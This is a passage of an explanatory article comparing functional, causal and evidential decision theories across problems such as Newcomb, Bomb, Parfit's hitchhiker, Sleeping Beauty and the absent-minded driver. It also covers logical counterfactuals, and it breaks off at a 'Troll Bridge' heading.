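| EDT | Conditional probability | Updateful | Physical |
| CDT | Counterfactual | Updateful | Physical |
| FDT | Counterfactual | Updateless | Algorithmic |
| Updateless evidential version | Conditional probability | Updateless | Algorithmic |

FDT differs from CDT in two of the three choices and from EDT in all three. So when FDT and EDT give different advice, we have to change one choice at a time to find out which difference is responsible.

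In the transparent Newcomb problem, a causal agent who sees a full box takes only that box if she both stops updating on what she sees and intervenes on the output of her decision function instead of her physical act. If she only stops updating, she still two-boxes, because the policy of two-boxing on a full box is better by $1,000*p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to a full box before seeing it. As we saw, she also two-boxes if she intervenes on the output of her decision function but still conditions on the full box. An evidential agent needs only to stop updating, because her policy is already evidence about the prediction.

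### Forgetting what is downstream

There is also more than one way to be updateless. In a logical graph, unlike an ordinary causal graph, an agent can already have observed the effects of an act she has yet to perform. The hitchhiker, for example, has observed that she is in the city, which depends on whether her decision function outputs "pay". When she imagines a different output, she must decide whether to keep that observation fixed.

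The March 2026 proposal to build logical graphs from conditional independence separates this decision from the more familiar one about cutting links. When an agent supposes an output, she may or may not forget the downstream facts she has observed. She also may or may not cut the links that lead into the output from its causes. The four combinations give these results for the hitchhiker:

| | Keeps downstream observations | Forgets downstream observations |
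|---|---|---|
| Cuts incoming links | Intervenes on her output; refuses to pay | Functional version; pays |
| Keeps incoming links | EDT; refuses to pay | Evidential variant; pays |

Only forgetting makes a difference to whether she pays. The proposal leaves open which of the two versions in the right-hand column is better.

Forgetting downstream facts is a smaller step than returning to the probabilities one had before any observation. Suppose a fair coin lands tails and a predictor asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, the predictor would have given her $10,000, provided that it expected her to pay after tails. (This problem is known as counterfactual mugging.) The coin is not downstream of her decision function, so an agent who forgets only downstream facts still knows that it landed tails. Paying is worth −$100 to her, and she refuses. By her probabilities before the toss,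 a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

so a fully updateless agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT never conditions on the observation, so it also recommends paying.

### The verdicts together

The table gives the recommendations of all four theories in the main problems. In the last five, the agent observes something informative before she chooses. The fourth of these is the threat that depends on a prediction, in the case where the predictor is accurate, and the fifth is MacAskill's Bomb problem.

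| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT | Updateless evidential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | Unstable | Stay | Stay |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke | Depends on the function |
| Prediction from nationality | One-box | Two-box | Two-box | One-box |
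| Transparent Newcomb, box full | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| XOR blackmail, letter received | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Predicted threat, threat received | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bomb, bomb in view | Right | Right | Left | Left |

The nationality verdicts are for an agent who doesn't know which nation tends to one-box. In the smoking lesion problem, the updateless evidential verdict depends on which function the agent believes is hers.

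FDT agrees with the updateless version of evidential decision theory in all five problems with an informative observation. They disagree on the nationality predictor and possibly the lesion problem, where a cause upstream of the agent's decision function also affects the outcome. We therefore can't use problems with an informative observation to settle whether FDT should condition or intervene, or problems with such an upstream cause to settle whether it should update.

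### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, concerns an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict her choice. It put a bomb in Left if it expected her to take Right, and otherwise left that box empty. It makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. A note explains that it expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

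Evidential and causal agents pay the $100 and live, while a functional agent takes the left box. Let *D* be the cost of burning to death, in dollars. By the probabilities she held before she saw the bomb, a policy of taking Left costs 10⁻²⁴ × *D* on average, because it is fatal only when the predictor errs. A policy of taking Right when she sees a bomb costs almost exactly $100. Left is better unless *D* is more than 10²⁶ dollars. If *D* is $1,000,000, the value of survival in Death in Damascus, the expected cost of Left is 10⁻¹⁸ dollars.

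A commenter on MacAskill's essay noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left box, she took it, and the prediction did not depend on how she would respond to a bomb. A real agent who follows functional decision theory and then sees a bomb can take Right like anyone else. MacAskill's objection works only if the predictor forecast the agent's response to a bomb. Elias Schmied fixes this in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (July 2026) by making the boxes transparent and stipulating that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

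MacAskill draws a general principle from the case and calls it Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any plausible decision theory must satisfy this, because the agent has no uncertainty for an expected utility theory to handle. Some Bayesians hold that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

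Guaranteed Payoffs applies to the hitchhiker as well. Once she is in the city, she knows that paying will leave her exactly $1,000 poorer, so the principle requires her not to pay. It also requires two-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem and giving in to the predicted threat. Accepting the principle because Bomb seems so clear means accepting these verdicts too, and anyone who thinks the hitchhiker rationally ought to pay, purely to promote her own interests, has already rejected it.

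Paying the driver differs from burning to death in a way that might lead someone to accept the first and reject the second. The hitchhiker who pays is in a situation that the driver's accurate prediction brought about, while the agent who takes the left box is in a situation that arises only because the prediction was wrong. This difference doesn't matter under either standard. Guaranteed Payoffs depends only on what each act will now bring the agent, and the ex ante calculation includes outcomes after errors in proportion to their probability.

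### The ex ante defense

In comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski defends the functional verdict by comparing the unlucky agent to a gambler. A gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favor knows that she lost, but that doesn't show the bet was bad. Similarly, under the description of Bomb, an agent who would take Left has overwhelming odds of never seeing a bomb.

The analogy has a weakness, because the gambler can't withdraw her bet, while the agent in front of the bomb can still choose either box. To defend taking Left now, Demski must also claim that the agent should follow the policy that was best beforehand, even when she could depart from it and live.

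Demski holds that the earlier probabilities are part of the problem. If MacAskill had specified only that Left contains a bomb and Right costs $100, a functional agent would take Right, since nothing else would depend on her choice. Functional theorists think that adding the predictor's record creates a different problem, while evidential and causal theorists think it changes nothing once the agent has read the note. Demski would accept Guaranteed Payoffs if "certainty" meant certainty under the earlier probabilities, but the principle would then not apply to Bomb.

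Game theorists already distinguish the two standards. We can draw a problem for a single player as a tree, with branches for her moves and for chance events. One standard selects the strategy with the highest expected payoff from the start of the tree. The other, subgame optimality, also requires each move to be best from its point in the tree onward. In Demski's view, an updateless theory uses only the first standard.

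MacAskill says that Yudkowsky and Soares never state the ex ante criterion in their paper, and that he doesn't find it compelling. According to Demski, they concentrated on harder cases, where uncertainty about logic makes it unclear what the earlier probabilities are. In Bomb, the criterion at least has a clear meaning, and applying it doesn't require a theory of impossible suppositions.

Bomb is therefore an objection to the updateless part of FDT. An agent who intervened on the output of her decision function but also conditioned on the bomb would take Right. An updateless evidential agent would take Left without intervening on anything. If the objection succeeds, it counts equally against updateless evidential decision theory, and it does not affect the functional argument for one-boxing in the original Newcomb problem and for cooperating with a twin.

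A functional theorist could respond by giving up only updatelessness. She would then have to two-box when the boxes are transparent, refuse to pay the driver, and pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares regard such results as signs of a defective theory, so they have reason to accept the verdict in Bomb instead.

### The dispute in 2026

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the argument in June 2026 with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. It argues that Bomb's rarity is irrelevant, because a theory of rational choice has to give the right answer in rare situations too. When the agent chooses, she knows that taking Left will kill her and bring her no benefit.

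The post also describes a less improbable case. While everyone in the world is asleep, a predictor simulates the agent to see whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. The predictor is right 99.9% of the time and wakes her only if it predicts that she would. Let *W* be the value of waking and *L* the value she would lose by cutting off her leg. Cutting it off has an ex ante value of 0.999(*W* − *L*), and keeping it has an ex ante value of 0.001*W*. An updateless agent who has been awake for thirty years therefore cuts off her leg if *L* is less than about 99.9% of *W*. The predictor was right about nearly all the agents who face this choice and follow the policy, so a functional theorist can't dismiss the case as a rare error.

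Bentham's Bulldog grants that these dispositions would be beneficial to have, but denies that it is rational to act on them. Functional theorists usually reply that functional agents earn more, but as in the original Newcomb problem, that depends on which agents we compare. Functional agents do better if we compare everyone the predictor studies, but worse if we compare only those who find a bomb.

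*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* answers with a version of the restriction to fair problems that also requires agents to know in advance which situations and simulations they might face. It argues that problems outside this class cancel out, because for every problem that rewards a given theory, we can imagine an opposite problem that rewards its rival. It says FDT wins in many of the remaining problems, including Parfit's hitchhiker.

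This defense makes the advice for one problem depend on the probability of others. A comment defending the post gives the example of a small Newcomb problem in which one-boxing earns $1,000 and two-boxing earns $1. In a second problem, a predictor pays $1 billion to anyone who would two-box in the small one. An agent who thinks the two problems are equally likely should two-box in the small one, and with these payoffs she should do so whenever the second problem has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Unlike an updateful causal agent, an updateless agent needs this probability even after she knows which problem she faces, and a description of only one problem doesn't provide it.

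Schmied proposes treating updatelessness as a commitment to following the policy one would have chosen beforehand, separate from the theory of rational choice. Whether to condition or intervene would remain a question for decision theory. As in MacAskill's separation of acts from characters, taking the left box could be irrational even if there is good reason to become a person who would take it. This keeps FDT's recommendations but gives up the claim, which Bentham's Bulldog rejects, that they are rational when the agent acts on them.

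Yudkowsky and Soares would not accept this division, because they want a theory that recommends the same act before and after an observation. Their opponents can accept the ex ante calculations and still deny that a rational agent needs this consistency. In Bomb, the functional theorist has to explain why an agent who can see the bomb should still be guided by the probability that it wouldn't be there.

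## Causal and evidential agents who are unsure which copy they are

A functional agent takes her choice to determine the output of her decision function everywhere it runs. Causal and evidential agents can sometimes reach the same answers by being unsure which copy they are. If a predictor works by simulating the agent, both the agent and her simulation face the boxes, and neither can tell from her own experience whether she is the real one.

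### A causal reason to take one box

Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent before filling the opaque box. Let *s* be her credence that she is the simulation, and suppose that she wants the real person to end up rich, whichever of the two she is. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If she is real, it costs her $1,000. The causal advantage of one-boxing is

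*s* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *s*) × $1,000 = $1,001,000*s* − $1,000,

which is positive when *s* is above 1/1001. If she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, one-boxing is better by $499,500. She is still following ordinary CDT, since she counts only what her act brings about.

A functional agent facing the same predictor puts the advantage at $999,000, twice the causal agent's figure. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain the difference in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* The causal agent influences either the prediction or the real choice, depending on which copy she is, while a functional agent believes she influences both.

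The same doubt can lead a causal agent to take only the full box, or to pay, even after she seems to have seen what is in the box or how the coin landed. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor has to show the simulation a full box to learn how she would respond to one, so the million dollars she sees may not be real. She leaves the $1,000 behind if *s* is above about one in a thousand. In counterfactual mugging, the request for $100 after tails may be part of a simulation that the predictor runs after the real coin landed heads. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, paying is worth $4,950 to her, the same as its ex ante value.

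The argument depends on whose money the agent cares about. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she might not know which twin she is, but if each twin wants money only for herself, defecting gains her $1,000 whichever twin she is.

### Does accurate prediction need a simulation?

Neal uses this argument to defend CDT. His statistical predictors are accurate enough for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices, but he doubts that they could be nearly perfect, because a choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks mid-calculation. He argues that a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail to be right 99.99% of the time. CDT would then recommend taking two boxes against the predictors that someone could build today and one box against the nearly perfect predictor of the original story. The common intuition that one should take one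 box in the original story would therefore not be evidence against CDT.

Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person is conscious. Someone who thinks a simulation would have no experiences can conclude from her own experiences that she is real, and Neal would then treat the predictor like a statistical one. He also assumes that the simulated participant cares about the real one. A simulation that cared only about its own future, which presumably ends soon after it chooses, would have nothing at stake. An agent following CDT should then choose as if she were real and again take both boxes. Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent, because a person who cares about her own future already cares about someone who merely resembles her present self.

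Neal's claim about what prediction requires is easier to dispute. It is plausible for participants whose thinking could go either way. But a predictor who knows that a participant firmly follows EDT can work out, without creating anyone who shares her experiences, that she will take one box. Against such a predictor, a causal agent can be sure she is real, so she two-boxes as usual.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might identify with the prediction anyway, on the grounds that anything certain to act exactly as she does should count as a copy of her. She would then one-box after all, but it is hard to say what it would mean for her to suspect that she is the prediction if the prediction were a few lines of reasoning on paper.

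A predictor whose simulations are unreliable might run several. Neal considers one who runs three and follows the majority. Each simulated participant, like the real one, takes one box with probability *p*, using her own randomizer. The agent has a 3/4 chance of being a simulation, and her choice then matters only if the other two simulations disagree. One-boxing is therefore better by

3/4 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

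This is zero when *p* is about 0.99983, and Neal shows that an agent who starts slightly above or below that value moves back to it. The policy is worth eight cents more than always taking one box, because the real participant occasionally collects the extra $1,000 and a single simulation that takes both boxes doesn't change the forecast.

But the same formula is negative when *p* is zero. If the agent is sure that the other three will take both boxes, her one vote for one-boxing changes nothing. She therefore takes both boxes too, and the real participant leaves with $1,000. A functional agent compares the policies directly and chooses 0.99983.

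### Two rules for self-locating belief

Philosophers usually use the Sleeping Beauty problem to discuss questions like how confident an agent should be that she is the simulation. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the procedure. How probable should she think tails is when she wakes?

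Under the self-indication assumption, she weights each possibility by the expected number of people in it who have her present experience. Tails produces two awakenings and heads one, so tails gets 2/3 and heads 1/3. Under the self-sampling assumption, she asks only whether each possibility contains anyone with her experience, and then divides its probability evenly among those who have it. Both results of the toss guarantee an awakening, so tails keeps its probability of 1/2, with 1/4 for each day. (There are other versions of self-sampling, which compare her with a wider class of people.)

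Neither rule is generally accepted. As recently as June 2026, *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans, 2026) offered new arguments against answering 1/2.

Cooper and colleagues show that a fallible predictor can put an agent in Sleeping Beauty's position. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin, simulates the agent on tails, and decides at random whether to fill the box on heads. This predictor is right 75% of the time. The agent's chance of being the simulation is 1/3 under the self-indication assumption and 1/4 under the self-sampling assumption. A causal agent one-boxes in both cases, with an expected advantage of about $332,700 under the first assumption and $249,250 under the second.

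Self-indication and self-sampling can lead to different choices when simulations are rare. Suppose the predictor simulates a causal agent in a fraction *m* of cases and otherwise fills the box at random, so that there are *m* expected simulations for every real participant. Under self-indication, she compares *m* × $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes when *m* is above 0.1%, which is exactly the threshold for a functional agent. Under self-sampling, her chance of being the simulation is *m*/2, so she one-boxes only when *m* is above about 0.2%.

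### The absent-minded driver

A puzzle that Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997 shows why self-indication suits CDT in a wider class of problems. A driver's route has two intersections that look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He gets 0 for exiting at the first, 4 for exiting at the second, and 1 for driving past both.

If he continues with probability *p* at each intersection, his ex ante expected utility is

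4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The best value of *p* is 2/3, which gives him 4/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought that the driver would want to abandon his plan once he was on the road. Suppose he can't randomize, so his best plan is to continue both times, which has a payoff of 1. At an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent.

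A causal driver who can randomize does keep to the best plan if he follows the self-indication assumption. Given that plan, he expects to reach the first intersection once and the second 2/3 of the time, so he gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If he continues past the first, he expects to follow the plan at the second, which is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. His causal values are

Exiting: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

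Continuing: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

He is indifferent, so the plan is ratifiable. (The values are higher than 4/3 because self-indication gives double weight to journeys with two intersections, and those never pay 0.)

The two values are equal because the driver's policy is ex ante optimal. If his policy is to continue with probability *p*, his causal values under self-indication are (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*) for continuing and 4*p*/(1 + *p*) for exiting. Multiplying the difference by 1 + *p*, the expected number of intersections he reaches, gives 4 − 6*p*, which is the rate at which his ex ante utility rises as *p* increases. At the best *p* this rate is zero, so the two acts have the same causal value. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on Piccione and Rubinstein and proves more generally that, in games where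 an agent may forget what she has done, every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable for a causal agent who follows the self-indication assumption.

A causal driver who follows the self-sampling assumption would abandon the plan. He would assign a probability of 2/3 to being at the first intersection, so continuing would have an expected value of 5/3, compared with 4/3 for exiting.

### The evidential driver

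EDT needs the opposite rule, self-sampling. An evidential driver treats his choice of *p* at this intersection as evidence that he uses the same *p* at the other. Under self-sampling, he divides the probability of each two-intersection journey equally between its intersections. He assigns the journey's whole payoff to each intersection, so the two halves sum to the journey's original expected value, and he values *p* at 4*p* − 3*p*². This is the ex ante formula, which is highest at *p* = 2/3, so he chooses 2/3.

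Tewolde and colleagues show that this result holds generally. An ex ante optimal policy is stable for an evidential agent who follows the self-sampling assumption, and any policy that is stable for her is also ratifiable for a causal agent who follows the self-indication assumption. The converses fail, so either kind of agent can settle on a policy that is not ex ante optimal.

A causal agent can choose badly because he considers changing only one act at a time. If the driver's payoffs were 1, 0 and 2 instead of 0, 4 and 1, he would do best to continue past both intersections. But if he expects to exit whenever he can, he is sure that he is at the first intersection. Exiting there gives him 1, while continuing would lead him to exit at the second and get 0, so he exits. If his policy were to continue with probability 1/4, he would see no reason to change it, even though it is the worst policy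 available. An evidential driver avoids these mistakes because he considers changing what he does at both intersections together.

An evidential agent can keep a worse policy when switching to a better one requires changing her responses to two observations at once. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which she may settle for a payoff of 1, although another policy would give her 5/4, because she can't improve by changing either response alone. The original formula for FDT also has the agent set her output for only one observation, which is a reason to prefer the version in which she chooses a whole rule.

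In Bomb, a causal agent who follows the self-indication assumption has two ratifiable policies if the predictor simulated her looking at a bomb. Suppose her policy is to take the right box. The simulated agent and the real one both see a bomb, so she assigns a probability of one half to being the simulation. Taking the left box would save the real person $100 if she is the simulation but would kill her if she is real, so she still takes the right box.

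Suppose her policy is to take the left box. The real agent then hardly ever sees a bomb, so anyone who sees one is almost certainly the simulation. If she took the right box, she would cause the predictor to plant a bomb for a real person who is going to take the left box, so she takes the left box too. Doubt about whether she is real can make the functional verdict look less reckless, but it doesn't require that verdict. If MacAskill stipulated that she knows she is real, a causal agent would take the right box, while a functional agent would still take the left.

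### Predictors who run no simulation

These theorems apply to exact copies. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a causal agent can treat other kinds of dependence as if they came from copies. In their main example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who has to decide twice because a drug erases her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. If she cooperates with probability *p*, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability

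1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

The story involves no simulations, but Theodora behaves as she would if, on each occasion, she ran three simulations of Dorothea, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. Dorothea can therefore reason as though there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, and give herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Under CDT, she may then cooperate with probability 0.88, which is the best policy ex ante. She may also defect every time, or cooperate with probability 0.36, which is the worst policy.

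Cooper and colleagues show that simulations can approximate any dependence that varies continuously with the agent's policy. The approximation can fail when the dependence jumps suddenly. Suppose a predictor can read the agent's exact probabilities and fills the opaque box only if she is at least 50% likely to take it alone. Her best policy is to one-box exactly half the time. A causal agent will randomize only if the two acts are equally good, and beliefs that made them equal with $1,000 in the transparent box would make them unequal with $2,000. The best policy is the same in both cases, so no sensible rule for self-locating belief can support it in both.

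The policy these theorems recover is also best in an evidential sense, because Cooper and colleagues evaluate a policy by conditioning on it. If the agent treated a forecast based on nationality as a copy of herself, she would one-box, like an updateless evidential agent but unlike a functional one. To match FDT, she would have to count as copies only processes that depend on the output of her decision function. She would then need to know which processes those are, a question functional theorists have trouble answering.

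### Counting copies twice

If evidential agents use the self-indication assumption instead, they count their copies twice. Suppose that Beauty can bet on tails each time she wakes. She wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $*x* if it landed heads. A policy of betting wins twice after tails and loses once after heads, so before the experiment she should accept any *x* below 2. When she wakes, an evidential Beauty who follows the self-indication assumption calculates

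2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $*x*,

and accepts any *x* below 4. The second awakening has already raised her probability of tails from 1/2 to 2/3, and she then counts its winnings as well. If *x* is 3, she loses 50 cents per experiment on average.

A causal Beauty counts only the bet she is making now. The highest odds that each kind of agent will accept on tails are:

| | Self-sampling (tails 1/2) | Self-indication (tails 2/3) |
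|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1:1 | 2:1 |
| EDT | 2:1 | 4:1 |

The correct odds are 2:1. An agent has to count the second awakening exactly once, either in her probabilities or in her payoffs. Conitzer reports a related result in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* In games whose payoffs add up across awakenings, causal agents who assign heads a probability of 1/3 maximize their ex ante payoff, while those who assign it 1/2 sometimes don't.

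Combining EDT with self-indication also gives an agent a reason to make copies of herself, which is an extreme case of what Lewis called managing the news. Suppose she wants to give as much as possible to a charity and can buy a $10 ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She plans to make 1,000 copies of herself in her present state of mind if the ticket wins. Winning then produces 1,001 people with her present experience, and losing produces one. Her probability of winning becomes 10.01/11, or 91%, so the ticket seems to be worth $91.

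Self-sampling doesn't always protect an evidential agent from a guaranteed loss. In *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs a set of bets on which evidential Beauties are sure to lose under either rule, provided they treat their choice in one situation as evidence about their choice in a different but symmetrical one.

A variant with colored rooms illustrates the problem. After tails, Beauty wakes once in a red room and once in a blue one, in random order. After heads, she wakes once, in a room whose color is random. When she wakes in the red room, even an evidential Beauty who follows self-sampling raises her probability of tails to 2/3, because tails guaranteed a red awakening and heads gave it only a 1/2 chance. If she also expects to bet the same way in the blue room, she again accepts odds of up to 4:1. If she takes the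 bet with *x* = 3 whenever she wakes, and also made an even bet of $2.50 on heads before the experiment, she loses 50 cents however the coin lands.

Functional agents face the same difficulty, because they also count what every copy does. If a functional Beauty used a probability of 2/3 for tails and set the output of her decision function to "bet", she would imagine winning twice and accept odds of 4:1. She gets the correct odds of 2:1 only if she keeps the probability of 1/2 she had before she woke.

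This restriction applies to ordinary evidence too. Suppose an agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time displays "true". She ought to bet on the statement at odds of up to 99:1. Now suppose the universe contains many copies of her, each with her own calculator, and she cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and bet as she does, but if it is false, only 1% do. An agent who first raises her probability to 99% and then adds up the copies' winnings will accept odds of up to 9,801:1, whether she follows EDT or FDT. To avoid this, she has to treat the display as an input to her decision function and evaluate the output using her original 50% probability. Functional theorists therefore have a reason to be updateless even in problems without a predictor.

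## Arguments that functional decision theory is a form of evidential theory

An evidential agent can stop updating on her observations, as a functional agent does, and choose among outputs of her decision function instead of physical acts. With both changes, she one-boxes whether or not the boxes are transparent, pays the driver once she is in the city, and refuses XOR blackmail. The claim that FDT is a form of EDT is most persuasive when we compare FDT with this revised theory. FDT adds only the *do* operator to it, and in many problems the operator changes nothing.

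### An evidential version of the formula

Yudkowsky and Soares raise the possibility in a footnote. Let F(*x*) be the output of the agent's decision function when she observes *x*. The value of an output *a* could be either of these:

Conditioning: E[V | F(*x*) = *a*]

Intervening: E[V | *do*(F(*x*) = *a*)]

As before, the observation *x* only picks out the relevant node. Yudkowsky and Soares use the second formula in their paper. They call the first "an evidential version of FDT" and say that some functional theorists hope to make it work.

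Conditioning has a large practical advantage, because it doesn't require a graph of logical dependencies, only a probability distribution over the outputs of the agent's function and everything else she cares about. Wei Dai, whose updateless decision theory came before FDT, seems to have had something like this in mind from the start. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* quotes an exchange in which Dai doesn't endorse using causal graphs here and hopes to get the right suppositions by conditioning a distribution that represents uncertainty about logic.

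The two formulas give the same values in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, because no arrows lead into the function in Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs of these problems. In both problems, any advantage of FDT over EDT comes from choosing the function's output instead of a physical act.

Critics object more generally that comparing FDT directly with EDT changes both what counts as the agent and how she chooses. If someone invented a "genetic" decision theory that treated people with the same genes as one agent, its followers would cooperate with their identical twins and earn more than causal agents who defected against theirs, but nobody would take this as evidence for the theory's rule of choice. A functional theorist can reply that the genetic theory gets the facts wrong, since identical twins often choose differently and two copies of a program don't. This is a good reason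 to prefer the functional description of the agent, but an evidential theorist can adopt that description too, so it isn't a reason to evaluate choices by intervening rather than conditioning.

### Twins who are not quite identical

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* argues that the choice between conditioning and intervening matters when two agents reason similarly but not identically. Real agents can't compute exactly what an ideal decision theory recommends. They might estimate expected utilities from random samples, or use rules of thumb when a planning problem is too hard. Two agents who aim at the same ideal will almost certainly approximate it differently, so they compute different functions, and each function needs its own node. Arrows run from the ideal theory to both nodes, but none runs between them.

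Suppose that two such agents play the twin prisoner's dilemma for the usual payoffs, and that their choices match 90% of the time, whichever act the agent chooses. If she conditions on her own output, her values are

Cooperating: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Defecting: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

If she sets her own output, the other player's node doesn't change, so defecting is worth $1,000 more and she defects. Levinstein and Soares say that a functional agent will cooperate with someone who runs "a close approximation" of her algorithm, but according to the post, their paper doesn't explain why a close approximation would be enough.

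The evidential agent's cooperation also depends on her being uncertain about what the ideal theory recommends. The post treats the two approximations as independent of each other given that recommendation, so an agent who was certain of it would learn nothing about the other player from her own output, and would defect even though she conditions on that output. If each approximation gives the ideal answer 94.7% of the time, the two match about 90% of the time. With these payoffs, the agent then cooperates unless her doubt about the ideal recommendation falls below about 1 in 16,000.

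According to the post, an agent who intervenes has no reason to cooperate on the chance that the other player approximates the theory exactly as she does, because there are too many possible approximations for this to be likely enough. How likely it has to be depends on the payoffs. Here she would be giving up $1,000 for a chance at $1,000,000, so a probability of 0.1% would be enough. With the payoffs of 7, 1, 10 and 4 from Topper's simulation, she would need more than 50%.

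Perhaps both players follow the ideal theory exactly in simple problems, such as a standard prisoner's dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. The post objects that they would have to draw the line in the same place. It treats a decision function as a complete table of responses to every situation, so two functions differ if they disagree about even one. This seems too strict, because in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula the agent sets only the output for the situation she is in. But their formula is strict in another way, because it identifies the node for that output partly by the agent's own probabilities and graph, and two people hardly ever share all of those.

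Agents might also converge on a standard method of approximation. Partial convergence would strengthen the correlation and so help agents who condition, but it would help agents who intervene only if the methods matched exactly. An agent with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. If agents begin with a few basic principles and improve on them over time, instead of approximating a shared ideal, the correlation could be so weak that even evidential agents defect.

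In another proposal, the agent imagines that she is running the ideal theory. She knows that the other player's approximation depends on the ideal, so when she supposes that the ideal theory gives a different output, she also supposes that the other player chooses differently. According to the post, this proposal fails when both players use it and know that they both do. Each expects the other to imagine a game between two ideal players, and therefore to cooperate. Each can then gain by defecting, so both defect.

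A commenter thinks the post takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously, because agents put these nodes in their models to predict what will happen when they decide, and different agents can reasonably draw them differently. The near-twins could then share a node, with occasional errors between the node and the act, like two calculators that cosmic rays sometimes hit. This would restore cooperation. But if an agent may draw a shared node wherever two processes correlate well enough, intervening will give her the same results as conditioning, which is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the two distinct.

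She needs a test of when two algorithms are similar enough to share a node. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes finding one as a second unsolved problem for FDT, separate from the problem of impossible suppositions. Solving only the problem of impossible suppositions would give "Self-FDT", which reliably cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The commenter doesn't want to solve the second problem by conditioning, though, because a player does best by defecting against someone who will cooperate anyway. On this view, a good theory should cooperate less readily than EDT but more readily than CDT.

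The same question arises for the predictor in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor approximates the agent's own reasoning, including its flaws, the forecast depends on her decision function and she one-boxes. If the predictor is only a good judge of her psychology, or models the ideal theory instead of her version of it, the forecast and her choice could be separate effects of a common cause, and an agent who evaluates her options by intervention might two-box.

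The post concludes that someone who wants similar agents to cooperate reliably should prefer conditioning, but that there is no neutral measure of success by which one version beats the other. *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar's proposal for building logical graphs, likewise suggests that an agent who does not cut the incoming links is more likely to cooperate with similar agents far away in a large universe.

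### Conditioning on a mathematical falsehood

Yudkowsky and Soares leave the evidential version in a footnote for a technical reason. Supposing that the agent's function gives an output it doesn't actually give means supposing a false mathematical sentence, and they know of no formal definition of probabilities conditional on such a sentence. An ordinary evidential agent can usually avoid undefined values by staying slightly uncertain about what she will do, but an agent who knows her own source code may lose that uncertainty just by thinking for long enough.

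Being certain of what she will do can also lead her to choose badly. Suppose she is choosing between $5 and $10 by looking for proofs of the form "if I take this bill, I will get that much". If she first proves that she will take the $5, she can also prove "if I take the $10, I will get nothing", because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The $5 now looks better, so she takes it, which makes her original conclusion true. Jessica Taylor discusses these "spurious counterfactuals" in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals* (2020).

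The usual precaution is the chicken rule, under which an agent who proves that she won't perform an act performs it immediately. As long as her logic is consistent, she can then never prove that she won't perform a given act. In probabilistic forms of the rule, she performs any act to which she gives probability zero, or a probability below some small threshold. Random exploration serves a similar purpose by making her try every act occasionally.

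### Troll Bridge

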